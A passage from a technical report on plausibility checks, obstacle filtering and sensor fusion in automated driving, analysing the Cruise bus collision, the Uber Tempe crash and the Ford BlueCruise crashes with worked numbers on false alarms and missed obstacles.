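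Many of these errors were tracks without gaps that lasted for more than two frames, so the simpler assertions would not flag them. Their boxes overlapped from frame to frame but changed in unlikely ways. Learned limits can be much tighter than a general maximum, such as 25 metres for length, but they also make rare objects suspicious. A real but exceptionally large transporter would rank high on the list. Fixy is intended for recordings, where an engineer would lose a few minutes checking the transporter, whereas a car that ignored it on the road could hit it. The labels Fixy learns from can also be faulty. Kang and colleagues found missing labels in 32 of the 46 scenes they searched in a public driving dataset.

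### How large an error has to be

Buerkle and colleagues tested how large position and speed errors must be before a simple monitor detects them. Their history check uses an object's speed and heading in two successive frames to calculate its acceleration and turn rate, and predicts its new position. It raises an alarm if either rate exceeds its limit or if the predicted and measured positions differ by more than their combined margins of error. A separate check divides the area around the car into cells and uses lidar points to estimate which cells contain something solid. It raises an alarm if a reported object covers no occupied cell or if an occupied cell belongs to no reported object.

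They added errors to perfect object lists from CARLA and counted how many the monitor found. The table gives the approximate error size above which each check found errors reliably, usually in more than 90% of cases.

| Error | History check | Lidar check |
|---|---|---|
| Brief position error | 0.4 m | 0.7 m |
| Permanent position error | Not detected | 0.7 m |
| Brief speed error | 2 m/s | Not detected |
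| Permanent speed error | 6 m/s | Not detected |

The lidar figures are for cells 0.5 metres wide. Reducing the width to 0.2 metres lowered the threshold for permanent errors to 0.4 metres. Lidar is also much better at exposing an object that appears too far away than one that appears too near, and catching the first kind of error is more useful for avoiding a collision.

The history check is weak against permanent speed errors because it compares positions only a fraction of a second apart. An error of 3 metres per second, which Buerkle and colleagues consider dangerous, shifts the predicted position by 0.3 metres in a tenth of a second. Over one second the shift would be 3 metres, and their analysis confirms that longer intervals usually help. But a car braking at 7 metres per second squared ends up 3.5 metres short of where it would have been at constant speed after one second, so a longer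 comparison has to allow for real manoeuvres.

With realistic noise in the positions, the history check's false-alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. If this rate applies to each object in each frame, a car tracking 30 objects at ten frames a second could have up to 1.5 false alarms every second. These would be tolerable if the planner responded by assuming a slightly worse speed for one object, but not if it braked each time. Together, the two checks took about 31 milliseconds on a low-power processor of a type that manufacturers can certify for safety functions.

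These results are probably optimistic for learned perception, because the errors were artificial and the brief ones occurred at random. As Buerkle and colleagues raised the probability of an error in each frame, the history check found a smaller share of the errors, because more of them continued from one frame to the next.

#### Finding a faulty sensor from its tracks

Averaged over many objects, plausibility checks can also reveal that a whole sensor or its software has a fault. Geissler and colleagues studied this for sensors beside the road. Their system divides its belief about each object into three parts: that it exists, that it does not, and that the evidence cannot settle the matter. It lowers these beliefs or shifts them between categories when an object lies outside a sensor's field of view, is behind another object or violates a limit. The existence probability is then

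p = m(exists) + ½ · m(unknown)

where m is the share of belief. A track that is only coasting cannot gain belief, so an old prediction does not become more credible with time.

One study simulated 12 radars along 600 metres of motorway and two lidars at a junction, and used a neural network to detect objects in the lidar data. Each test introduced one fault and compared five-second averages with normal operation.

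| Fault | Existence probability nearby | Share of objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radar turned by a few degrees | Falls | Rises for the faulty radar |
| Confirmation threshold too low on one radar | Falls | Rises for the neighbouring radars |
| Mud on one lidar | Falls | Rises for the faulty lidar |

In the second fault, the faulty radar confirms many false tracks. Its neighbours cannot detect these objects, so the system records a miss for each neighbour. An engineer who looked only at missed objects would suspect the working sensors, much as the flight computers near Pamplona rejected the working vane. The lower existence probability helps to locate the problem, but the method assumes that only one fault is present at a time.

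Such statistics suit maintenance better than emergency braking, because five seconds is too long to decide whether a single pedestrian is real. The junction was harder to monitor than the motorway. Vehicles that turn and accelerate are harder to track, so the existence probability varied there even without a fault.

### Errors that stay consistent

Suppose a detector places a stationary car 45 metres ahead when it is 40 metres ahead, and the error stays at 5 metres as the automated car approaches. The predicted and measured positions agree in every frame, so the residuals are close to zero. The tracker confirms the track after three frames, and its speed, size and class are all plausible. No test of smoothness can find this error, which is why the history check in the study by Buerkle and colleagues detected no permanent position errors of any size.

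A physical check can still work if it compares each detection with the sensor's raw data rather than with earlier detections. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) tested this for the heading of a vehicle that a neural network had detected by radar. Heading matters because a 5-degree error shifts the predicted position of a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second by 1.7 metres after one second.

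Their software calculates what the radar should receive from a vehicle in the reported position. It accounts for which sides are visible, how strongly each part reflects at that angle, and the extra spread of speeds that rotating wheels produce. It repeats the calculation for 21 headings, spanning 10 degrees either side of the network's estimate, and selects the one whose expected reflections best match the measured ones.

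In 1,192 test frames, the share with a heading error of at least 5 degrees fell from 23.7% to 15.9%, and the share with an error below 2 degrees rose from 34.5% to 41.8%. The check does not use earlier frames, so in principle it can correct an error that persists. But it removed only about a third of the large errors, and it cannot fully correct an error above 10 degrees, which is outside its search range. The recordings were made indoors with a stationary radar that had a range of 25 metres. They show a single car, and the network had been trained on that same car. Traffic with many types of vehicle would be a much harder test.

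The check can also make an accurate estimate worse. When Engert and colleagues started from the true heading on their training recordings, the software still changed it by 3.35 degrees on average. Its physical model is approximate, so it might be better to apply a correction only when the match improves by a clear margin.

### When the motion model is wrong

Every check that uses a prediction assumes that the underlying model fits the object. A collision in San Francisco on 23 March 2023 shows what can happen when the model does not fit. A driverless Cruise car was behind a city bus with two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow.

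The software inferred that the front section, which the car could no longer see, was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The car therefore braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour), causing minor damage and no injuries. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car reacted to the predicted motion of the front section rather than the actual motion of the rear section.

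The model was generally reasonable, because the rear of such a bus follows the front. It failed because the software kept using an outdated estimate of the front section's motion when the visible rear section provided newer evidence. A check that compared measurements only with this model could have flagged the correct ones as implausible.

Gating can make this kind of error worse, although Cruise describes a prediction error, not a rejected detection. If a bus brakes at 3 metres per second squared while a tracker keeps predicting constant speed, the prediction is 1.5 metres too far ahead after one second. With the gate from the earlier example, the tracker would then start to reject correct detections of the bus. Trackers normally avoid this by updating their speed estimate with every detection, but this doesn't work if they give the motion model too much weight.

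A software release on 12 January 2023 had introduced the faulty behaviour. Cruise updated all its vehicles two days after the collision and recalled the earlier software, which had been in 300 driving systems. By then, its cars had travelled more than a million miles without a driver and had no other collision of this kind. The company's simulations indicated that a repeat was extremely unlikely even in similar conditions, because it depended on the positions of both vehicles, the car's speed and the bus braking within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view.

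A safer design would use the inferred motion of a hidden part only to make the car drive more cautiously than the motion of the visible part requires. The rear of the bus was visible and slowing, so the car would have braked for it under that rule.

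## Filters that discard real obstacles

Every check that removes false detections also removes some real ones. Designers accept this because a perception module runs so often that even a very low error rate produces frequent false alarms. At 20 frames a second, a module processes 72,000 frames an hour. If it reports a nonexistent obstacle in one frame out of 100,000, the car has a false alarm about every 83 minutes on average.

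Real emergencies are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose that in 1,000 hours of driving, a car has to brake hard for a real obstacle once and has 720 false alarms. If it braked hard every time, only about one hard stop in 700 would be necessary. Errors from learned models tend to last for several frames, so in practice the false frames would form fewer but longer alarms, which are harder to filter out.

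Needless braking can cause a crash. If two cars travel at 20 metres per second and brake equally hard, but the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap between them must be at least 30 metres to avoid a collision. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, the safety engineer Ladkin (2019) expected frequent rear-end collisions if automated cars braked hard where human drivers would not.

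Accident records offer only limited evidence that needless braking leads to rear-end crashes. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode in the roughly 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The board does not give the causes, so needless braking may or may not have contributed.

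### What a higher threshold costs

The simplest filter is a threshold on the strength of the evidence. Suppose that this strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that its average is 0 when the road is clear and 6 when there is an obstacle. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t is the threshold, then

false alarms per frame = 1 − Φ(t)

share of obstacles missed = Φ(t − 6)

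The table shows the result at 20 frames a second.

| Threshold | False alarms per hour | Obstacles missed in a single frame |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 72 | 0.2% |
| 4.26 | 0.72 | 4.1% |
| 5.20 | 0.0072 | 21% |

Raising the threshold from 4.26 to 5.20 makes false alarms a hundred times rarer but makes the detector miss five times as many obstacles. A better sensor can reduce both errors. If the average strength for a real obstacle were 7 instead of 6, the detector would miss 0.3% of obstacles, with 0.72 false alarms an hour.

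Waiting for confirmation, as trackers do, also reduces false alarms but delays the response. Uber chose this approach for its test cars.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car had been travelling at about 72 km/h. The table is based on the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's data.

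| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle, from radar | None | None |
| 5.2 s | Other, from lidar | Static | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Static | None |
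| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 s | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around the object |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Braking suppressed for 1 second |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Warning sound and plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | No change | No change | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never predicted that she would cross the road. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. After reclassifying the woman, it had no measured speed for her, so it usually predicted she would stay where she was. When an object's class stayed the same for long enough, the software predicted a path from the positions it had and a typical goal for that class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic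 lane, this goal was to continue along the lane.

The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other". It treated them as static and ignored them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so it could not predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk. It could make that prediction only from a pedestrian's observed speed, and only if it classified the person as a pedestrian continuously.

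These rules used up the time in which ordinary braking would have prevented the collision. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before impact, and about 48 metres away at 2.6 seconds. Uber limited automated braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped within these limits in about 42 metres, so a correct prediction at 2.6 seconds would have been just early enough.

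#### One second without braking

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber told investigators it had added this "action suppression" because it was concerned about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and the human operator time to take over.

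The car covered about 19 metres during that second. The software still calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The software therefore sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

This filter delayed the car's response only in emergencies, when a hazard appeared so late that the car had to brake hard and had the least time to react. If gentle braking was enough, the car could respond at once.

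Removing only the delay would have helped little. If the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit the woman at roughly 56 km/h, because Uber's limits let braking build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. Losing her track history in the preceding seconds did more harm than the delay.

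Uber relied on the operator to notice real obstacles that the filter discarded, but the car did not alert her when the suppression began. She had looked down towards the centre console, where she kept her phone, for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

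The Volvo's own emergency braking system was off because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the car had no rule for conflicting brake commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also showed that the system could avoid the collision or greatly reduce the speed.

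#### The comparison with Qantas 72

The one-second delay resembles the 1.2-second memory in the Airbus A330 that dived during Qantas flight 72. Designers added both timers to keep brief false values from causing violent manoeuvres. In both cases, the danger came from what the software did when the timer ended.

The errors went in opposite directions, however. The A330's filter let through a false value that caused an unnecessary manoeuvre, while the filter in Tempe delayed the response to a real person. The A330's computers used the last good value while they waited. Uber's software had no safe substitute during its delay, because keeping the car's speed towards a pedestrian was itself dangerous. A waiting period suits a sensor whose last value remains usable for a second, but it is a poor choice when the car could reach the obstacle in that time.

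#### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing in December 2018. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the street outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression in steps, shortening the delay and testing the effect each time. It also allowed braking even when it could only soften an impact, and let it build up four times as fast. Volvo's emergency braking system stayed active, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's commands should take priority.

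In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which prevented the collision. The simulation tested the changes together, so it doesn't show which were necessary.

Uber also reported that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. This suggests that false alarms were a smaller problem than Uber had feared, but the evidence is limited because the cars were now driving at no more than 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 9 metres, so it only needs to react to nearby objects, which are easier to identify.

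### Why car radars discount stationary objects

Tempe involved a filter on actions. Many driver-assistance systems filter the sensor data earlier and give little weight to stationary objects that they detect by radar. A radar measures distance from the time its signal takes to return, and speed along the line of sight from the change in the signal's frequency. If a car travels at speed v, it approaches a stationary object at an angle θ from its direction of travel with

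closing speed = v · cos θ

A stopped car, a road sign and a bridge straight ahead all have the same closing speed, which equals the speed of the car carrying the radar. A moving vehicle has a different closing speed, so the radar can easily distinguish it from the background.

The radar has to measure height to tell a stopped car from a bridge, and many car radars measure it poorly because they have few antennas stacked vertically. A bridge 5 metres above the radar is only 1.9 degrees above the horizontal at a distance of 150 metres. At 50 metres the angle is 5.7 degrees, which is easier to measure, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 64 metres to stop at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. A system that waits until it can reliably tell the two apart will therefore often brake too late to stop.

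### Ford BlueCruise and stopped vehicles

Two crashes in 2024 show the consequences. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, and allows hands-free driving on some motorways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that one car hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio at about 120 km/h and the other hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at about 117 km/h. The crashes killed three people. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away.

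Two functions could have slowed the cars. The first was adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead. Ford designed it so that, above 65 miles per hour (105 km/h), it does not respond to stationary vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told investigators that the software might otherwise mistake signs, overpasses or bridge supports for stopped cars and brake suddenly in fast traffic. The owner's manual did not mention this limit.

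Automatic emergency braking had no such speed limit for vehicles, but it required high confidence from the combined radar and camera data. In Philadelphia, the combined system detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact but did not request emergency braking, because its confidence that the car was a threat was too low. The camera had registered no threat, and according to the NTSB, the detection most likely came from the radar.

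The Philadelphia data show that the system detected a real obstacle but did not act on it. Acting on it might not have prevented the crash, because even full braking for the last 0.4 seconds would have reduced the speed by only about 14 km/h. The data do not show whether the radar had received weaker reflections from the car earlier. The car in San Antonio recorded less data, so the role of its emergency brake is harder to reconstruct.

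The NTSB gave the drivers' inattention as the probable cause of both crashes, with alcohol as a further cause in Philadelphia. In San Antonio it also listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor. Ford told CNN that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This doesn't contradict the NTSB's account, since a cruise control that ignores a stopped vehicle because of its speed is working as its designers intended.

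#### The defect inquiry

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, is conducting a separate inquiry. In January 2025, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 129,000 cars (*Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise*, 2025). NHTSA gives 62 miles per hour, rather than 65, as the speed at which cruise control stops responding to stationary objects, but the difference does not matter for these crashes.

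NHTSA found four more frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, two involving BlueCruise cars and two involving Ford models with a related hands-on system. Many drivers who had not crashed also reported having to brake hard because cruise control had failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle. NHTSA concluded that the system's limits at motorway speeds and at night appeared to be factors, which is weaker than a finding of a defect.

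The NTSB finished its work in March 2026. CBT News, reporting on the NTSB's findings, said NHTSA's examination was continuing. According to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*, the NTSB found that even the latest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes.

#### Tests that ended below the filter's speed

The Mach-E had performed well in tests of its emergency braking, but those tests could not expose a weakness that appears only at motorway speeds. The American tests of automatic braking with a stopped vehicle went up to 25 mph, and the European tests went up to 80 km/h (about 50 mph).

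From September 2029, a new US standard for emergency braking will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 miles per hour, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 miles per hour, the brakes must activate, but the standard sets no minimum speed reduction. A manufacturer could therefore meet it above 62 miles per hour with a system that brakes only just before impact.

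### What investigators have established about Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot also steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. *Highly Automated Vehicles*, Sumwalt's (2019) testimony to the US Senate as NTSB chairman, describes investigations of four crashes with Autopilot engaged, three of them fatal. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla hit a lorry that was crossing the road. A 2019 crash in Delray Beach was very similar.

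Sumwalt emphasised that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, though it had not designed the system for them, and that the Williston driver had stopped paying attention. These findings do not show that the software detected an obstacle and then discarded it, so the Autopilot crashes are weaker evidence about filters than the BlueCruise crashes, where investigators had Ford's account of its design.

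Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall 2 million vehicles to make their driver-assistance system safer, according to CBT News. A more recent fatal crash probably has little bearing on filtering. In July, Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that NTSB investigators had confirmed the driver overrode Tesla's Full Self-Driving system. NHTSA was also investigating at the time.

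### Phantom braking

Phantom braking, or braking for an obstacle that does not exist, is the error that Ford and Uber were trying to avoid. On a freeway, it could be as deadly as missing a real obstacle. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cases in which cars stopped completely on freeways before fatal impacts. If false detections made the cars stop, these crashes involved the opposite error from those in San Antonio and Philadelphia. But a technical fault or something the driver did can also stop a car, so the fact that Autopilot was active does not establish why these cars stopped.

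Phantom braking is harder to recognise in accident data than a missed obstacle. When a car misses an obstacle, investigators can examine the vehicle it hit. Phantom braking shows up as a rear-end collision in which the driver behind followed too closely or reacted too late, and investigators need the front car's internal data to learn why it braked. The 25 rear-end collisions of Uber's test cars illustrate this problem. To justify a strict filter, a designer should therefore measure how many needless stops it prevents and how hard the car would have braked in each.

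### Less dangerous filters

Keeping an object's earlier positions when its class changes takes almost no extra work, because the tracker already has them. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and a pedestrian 72 metres ahead and 5 metres to the left of its path is walking towards that path at 1.4 metres per second. Both will reach the same point in about 3.6 seconds. A rule that predicts her path from her movement would reveal the conflict whether the software classifies her as a pedestrian, a bicycle or a vehicle. Ladkin criticised Uber's design for making such a rule impossible.

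The old positions can mislead if the tracker has confused two objects, for example when a pedestrian passes in front of a parked car. A change of class may signal such a mistake. The software can then keep the history but assume more uncertainty about the object's speed. This would have helped little in Philadelphia, where the system had detected the stationary car for less than half a second.

A car that treats unknown objects as obstacles won't ignore an object just because it failed to classify it. Cruise's software similarly treated everything other than a motor vehicle as a pedestrian. However, a car following this rule may brake for a plastic bag or a cloud of steam. Applying the rule to distant radar reflections would make the car brake for bridges, so the rule works only if the car can also measure whether the object is solid and in its way.

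Braking in stages reduces the harm that uncertainty can cause. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second detects a possible obstacle 40 metres ahead and needs one second to verify it. If the obstacle is real, the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The table ignores the short time the brakes take to build up force.

| Braking during the first second | If the obstacle is real | Speed lost by then if it is not |
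|---|---|---|
| None | Hits it at 39 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | Stops about 1 m short | 11 km/h |
| 7 m/s² | Stops about 11 m short | 25 km/h |

Moderate braking avoids the collision and disrupts the traffic behind much less than hard braking does. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, moderate braking for a false alarm shrinks the gap by 3 metres in that time, compared with 7 metres for hard braking. Uber's filter did not allow moderate braking during its one-second delay.

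Braking in stages also lets the required evidence depend on how harmful a mistake would be. Taylor and colleagues derived a threshold of 1/(1 + λ) for keeping a detection. It applies to braking too, if λ is the number of needless actions a designer would accept to avoid one missed obstacle. A designer who would accept 1,000 needless episodes of light braking but only 20 needless emergency stops would have the car brake lightly at a probability of 0.1% and hard at 4.8%. These probabilities are hard to calibrate, though, because the events are so rare.

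Ford already required less certainty for warnings than for emergency braking. In Philadelphia, though, the system requested a warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to respond. A lower threshold doesn't help if the sensors provide almost no evidence until so late.

Ford made its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed because false detections are more likely at long range and sudden braking is more disruptive. But the harm from missing a real vehicle also rises steeply with speed. According to a study cited by the NTSB, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at an impact speed of 74 miles per hour and below 1% at 39. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 miles per hour could slow to 39 before impact if it braked fully from about 44 metres away. Braking too late to prevent a collision can therefore still save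 lives, which is a strong reason not to switch off the response altogether.

The harm a false alarm can do also depends on the traffic behind the car. A car with rear-facing sensors could brake hard on weaker evidence when the road behind it is empty, and begin braking more gently when another vehicle is close behind.

If the sensors cannot support a less strict filter at high speed, the manufacturer can restrict the speed instead. Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 miles per hour, although its cruise control stopped responding to stationary vehicles at 65. The NTSB recommended federal guidelines that would limit the speed of such systems according to their capabilities. It also concluded that the warning and emergency braking in Philadelphia would have been more likely to help at the posted limit of 45 miles per hour.

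## Deciding between camera, lidar and radar when they disagree

In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's radar and camera apparently disagreed about the stationary car, and the Ford did not brake. Every system with more than one sensor needs a rule for such conflicts. A good rule accounts for current conditions, because a sensor that detects nothing may be facing a clear road or may be unable to detect an obstacle in those conditions.

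### What each sensor measures and what degrades it

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light from each direction. It is the best of the three sensors for telling a child from a road sign, but a single image doesn't record distance, so the perception module has to estimate it. Lidar measures distance directly, and its points show an object's shape. Radar measures distance and closing speed, but *ObsDriveBench* (2026) describes its information about shape and position as coarse. According to *AD²* (2026), metal strengthens a radar signal while wood is almost transparent to it, and lidar works less well on dark and mirror-like surfaces.

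| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Low contrast, more noise | Little effect, because lidar supplies its own light | No effect |
| Low sun | Overexposed areas | Some extra noise | No effect |
| Fog or smoke | Contrast fades with distance | False points nearby, shorter range | Very little effect |
| Rain or snow | Low contrast, drops on the lens | Points from drops and flakes, fewer from objects | Small effect |
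| Dirt on the sensor | Blurred or hidden areas | Missing areas, shorter range | Weaker signal |

Fog affects lidar much more than radar because of the size of the droplets, which are usually a few hundredths of a millimetre across or less. They scatter lidar light, which has a wavelength of about 0.0009 millimetres, but leave car radar waves, at about 4 millimetres, almost undisturbed. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) gives the same explanation for smoke.

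*Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) describes how fog weakens a laser pulse's echo from a solid object and how the droplets add another echo at the wrong distance. A lidar can therefore miss a real car and report something in empty air at the same time. In the tests in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019), fog produced a cloud of false points around the sensor and greatly shortened its range. When visibility was 36 metres, the lidars from one manufacturer could detect every target, while those from another still had difficulty with the more distant ones.

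Smoke has similar effects. *See Through Smoke* (2019) tested a robot in a corridor filled with artificial smoke. Even in the lightest smoke, the lidar showed many objects that did not exist and missed real ones. The cameras failed too, but a map made from radar data remained accurate at all three smoke densities. In an outdoor test in *AF-RLIO* (2025), a method that estimated a robot's position from lidar had an error of 12.8 metres in dense smoke, compared with 0.55 metres for a method that also used radar. Neither test measured whether radar could detect a person in the smoke, which is harder than following a wall.

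Radar's reputation for reliability rests partly on assumption. The benchmark in *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) adds simulated fog and rain to camera and lidar data but leaves the radar data unchanged, because its designers had no validated model of how radar degrades. Radar also faces threats other than fog and rain. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of sensor faults, cites work on signal loss from sediment on radar sensors and on the effects of misalignment.

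These patterns can help trace a disagreement to its cause. If the lidar detects a pedestrian at night and the camera does not, darkness is a likely explanation, and the system should use the lidar's detection. If the lidar reports an object 3 metres ahead in fog and the radar does not, the lidar points may come from droplets. But if the camera and lidar both detect a wooden pallet on the road, the radar's failure to detect it is only weak evidence that the pallet isn't there.

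A sensor that has turned out of alignment shifts every object in the same direction. A turn of 1 degree places an object 50 metres away about 0.9 metres to one side. A learned error usually affects only one object. When no known condition explains a disagreement, a learned error in one of the modules becomes the more likely cause.

### Where fusion hides a conflict

Whether a system can notice a disagreement depends on the stage at which it combines its sensors.

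| What the system combines | Evidence that remains | Where a conflict is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, such as pixels and lidar points | Even weak signals from each sensor | In single points and pixels, before the system has identified any object |
| Learned features, the numbers inside a network | Many of the weak signals | Inside the network, where it is hard to interpret |
| Finished object lists | Only what each detector reported | Between the lists, object by object |

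Combining sensor data early helps with objects that each sensor detects only faintly. Suppose a half-hidden pedestrian scores 0.15 from the camera detector and 0.30 from the lidar detector. Autoware's thresholds are 0.2 for the camera and 0.35 for lidar, so neither detector's output includes her, and comparing the outputs reveals no conflict. A network that received features from both sensors might have detected her.

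The disadvantage is that such a network produces one list of objects with a single score for each. A score of 0.6 may mean that both sensors provided moderate evidence, or that one provided strong evidence and the other none. The controller cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot detect when a sensor has stopped contributing. Baidu's Apollo software avoids this by running a separate detector for each type of sensor and fusing the resulting lists. A designer who wants the accuracy of early fusion can run a single-sensor detector beside the fused network and compare their lists, though this takes more computing power.

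### How fusion networks perform with a degraded sensor

A network that fuses camera and lidar data can also come to depend on both sensors. Many such networks convert camera images and lidar points into features on a shared overhead map. According to *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), the accuracy of these networks falls substantially when data from one sensor are missing, corrupted or noisy.

*MambaFusion* (2026) reports mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, for nuScenes-C, a version of the nuScenes recordings with 20 kinds of artificial corruption, including bad weather, sensor noise and motion blur. The table includes three earlier fusion networks, whose scores are calculated from the margins that *MambaFusion* reports.

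| Network | Average score on corrupted data |
|---|---|
| MambaFusion | 68.5 |
| RoboFusion | 63.9 |
| BEVFusion | 61.3 |
| TransFusion | 58.8 |

MambaFusion scored 74.9 on normal data and lost 8.55% of that score when the data was corrupted. RoboFusion lost 8.58%. MambaFusion's lead over RoboFusion therefore comes almost entirely from higher accuracy on normal data, and it handles a degraded sensor hardly any better.

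An average over 20 kinds of corruption can also hide a serious weakness. MambaFusion lost 6.4 points on average, but a network that lost 5 points under each of 19 kinds of corruption and 33 under the last would have the same average. A designer needs the score for each condition the vehicle will meet. *MambaFusion* lists snow as a limitation.

Researchers have tried several ways to make fusion less fragile. MambaFusion's training randomly removed a sensor's data, with a probability of 15%, so that the network would learn to work without it. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) adds small modules that correct a damaged sensor's data before it reaches an existing fusion network. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) separates the features camera and lidar share from those specific to each sensor. Its tests showed that the shared features do not always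 fail together when one or both sensors are corrupted, so the network can use those that remain.

These methods may reduce errors, but a network that tolerates fog still doesn't signal to the controller when fog has made its output unreliable. Many of the methods also target corruptions chosen in advance, as *SARFusion* (2026) points out.

### Rules for two or three channels

With separate object lists, a designer can decide how many channels must report an object before the car responds. Suppose each channel misses a share m of real objects and raises a false alarm in a share f of its decisions. If the channels err independently, the results are

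either of two: misses m², false alarms 1 − (1 − f)²

both of two: misses 1 − (1 − m)², false alarms f²

two of three: misses 3m² − 2m³, false alarms 3f² − 2f³

The table uses m = 1% and f = 0.1%, with ten decisions a second.

| Rule | Objects missed | False alarms per decision | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 0.1% | 36 |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 0.2% | 72 |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.0001% | 0.04 |
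| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 0.1 |

Requiring both channels to detect an object nearly eliminates false alarms but misses twice as many objects as one channel alone. Accepting a detection from either channel nearly eliminates misses but doubles the false alarms. Requiring two of three channels to agree reduces both errors compared with a single channel, which explains its popularity in aviation. These estimates are too optimistic if the channels tend to fail together, as learned channels often do.

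A system can use different rules for different actions. The car could brake lightly when any channel reports an obstacle and brake hard once a second channel confirms it. This works well with the staged braking described earlier, because most of the 72 false alarms an hour would then slow the car only slightly. That may still be too many slowdowns for passengers, so the designer would also need better channels or a short confirmation period.

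When one sensor degrades, a fixed two-of-three vote can become a different rule for the other two. If fog makes the lidar miss everything, both remaining sensors must report an object, and the share of missed objects rises about 67-fold, from 0.03% to 2%. If the lidar instead reports false objects everywhere, a report from either remaining sensor is enough for a majority, and false alarms become about 670 times as common. A system that detects the lidar failure can leave the lidar out and choose a rule for the other two sensors.

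The same problem occurs at the edge of a sensor's field of view. A pedestrian beside the car may be visible to the lidar but outside the field of view of a forward-facing radar. The system should count only channels that could have detected her, because the radar would return no detection there whether or not she was present.

### Weighting sensors by conditions

Instead of counting votes, a system can estimate how strongly each report or silence supports the existence of an object. It starts with the odds that an object is at a given place and multiplies them by a factor for each sensor:

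factor if the sensor reports an object = (1 − m) / f

factor if it does not = m / (1 − f)

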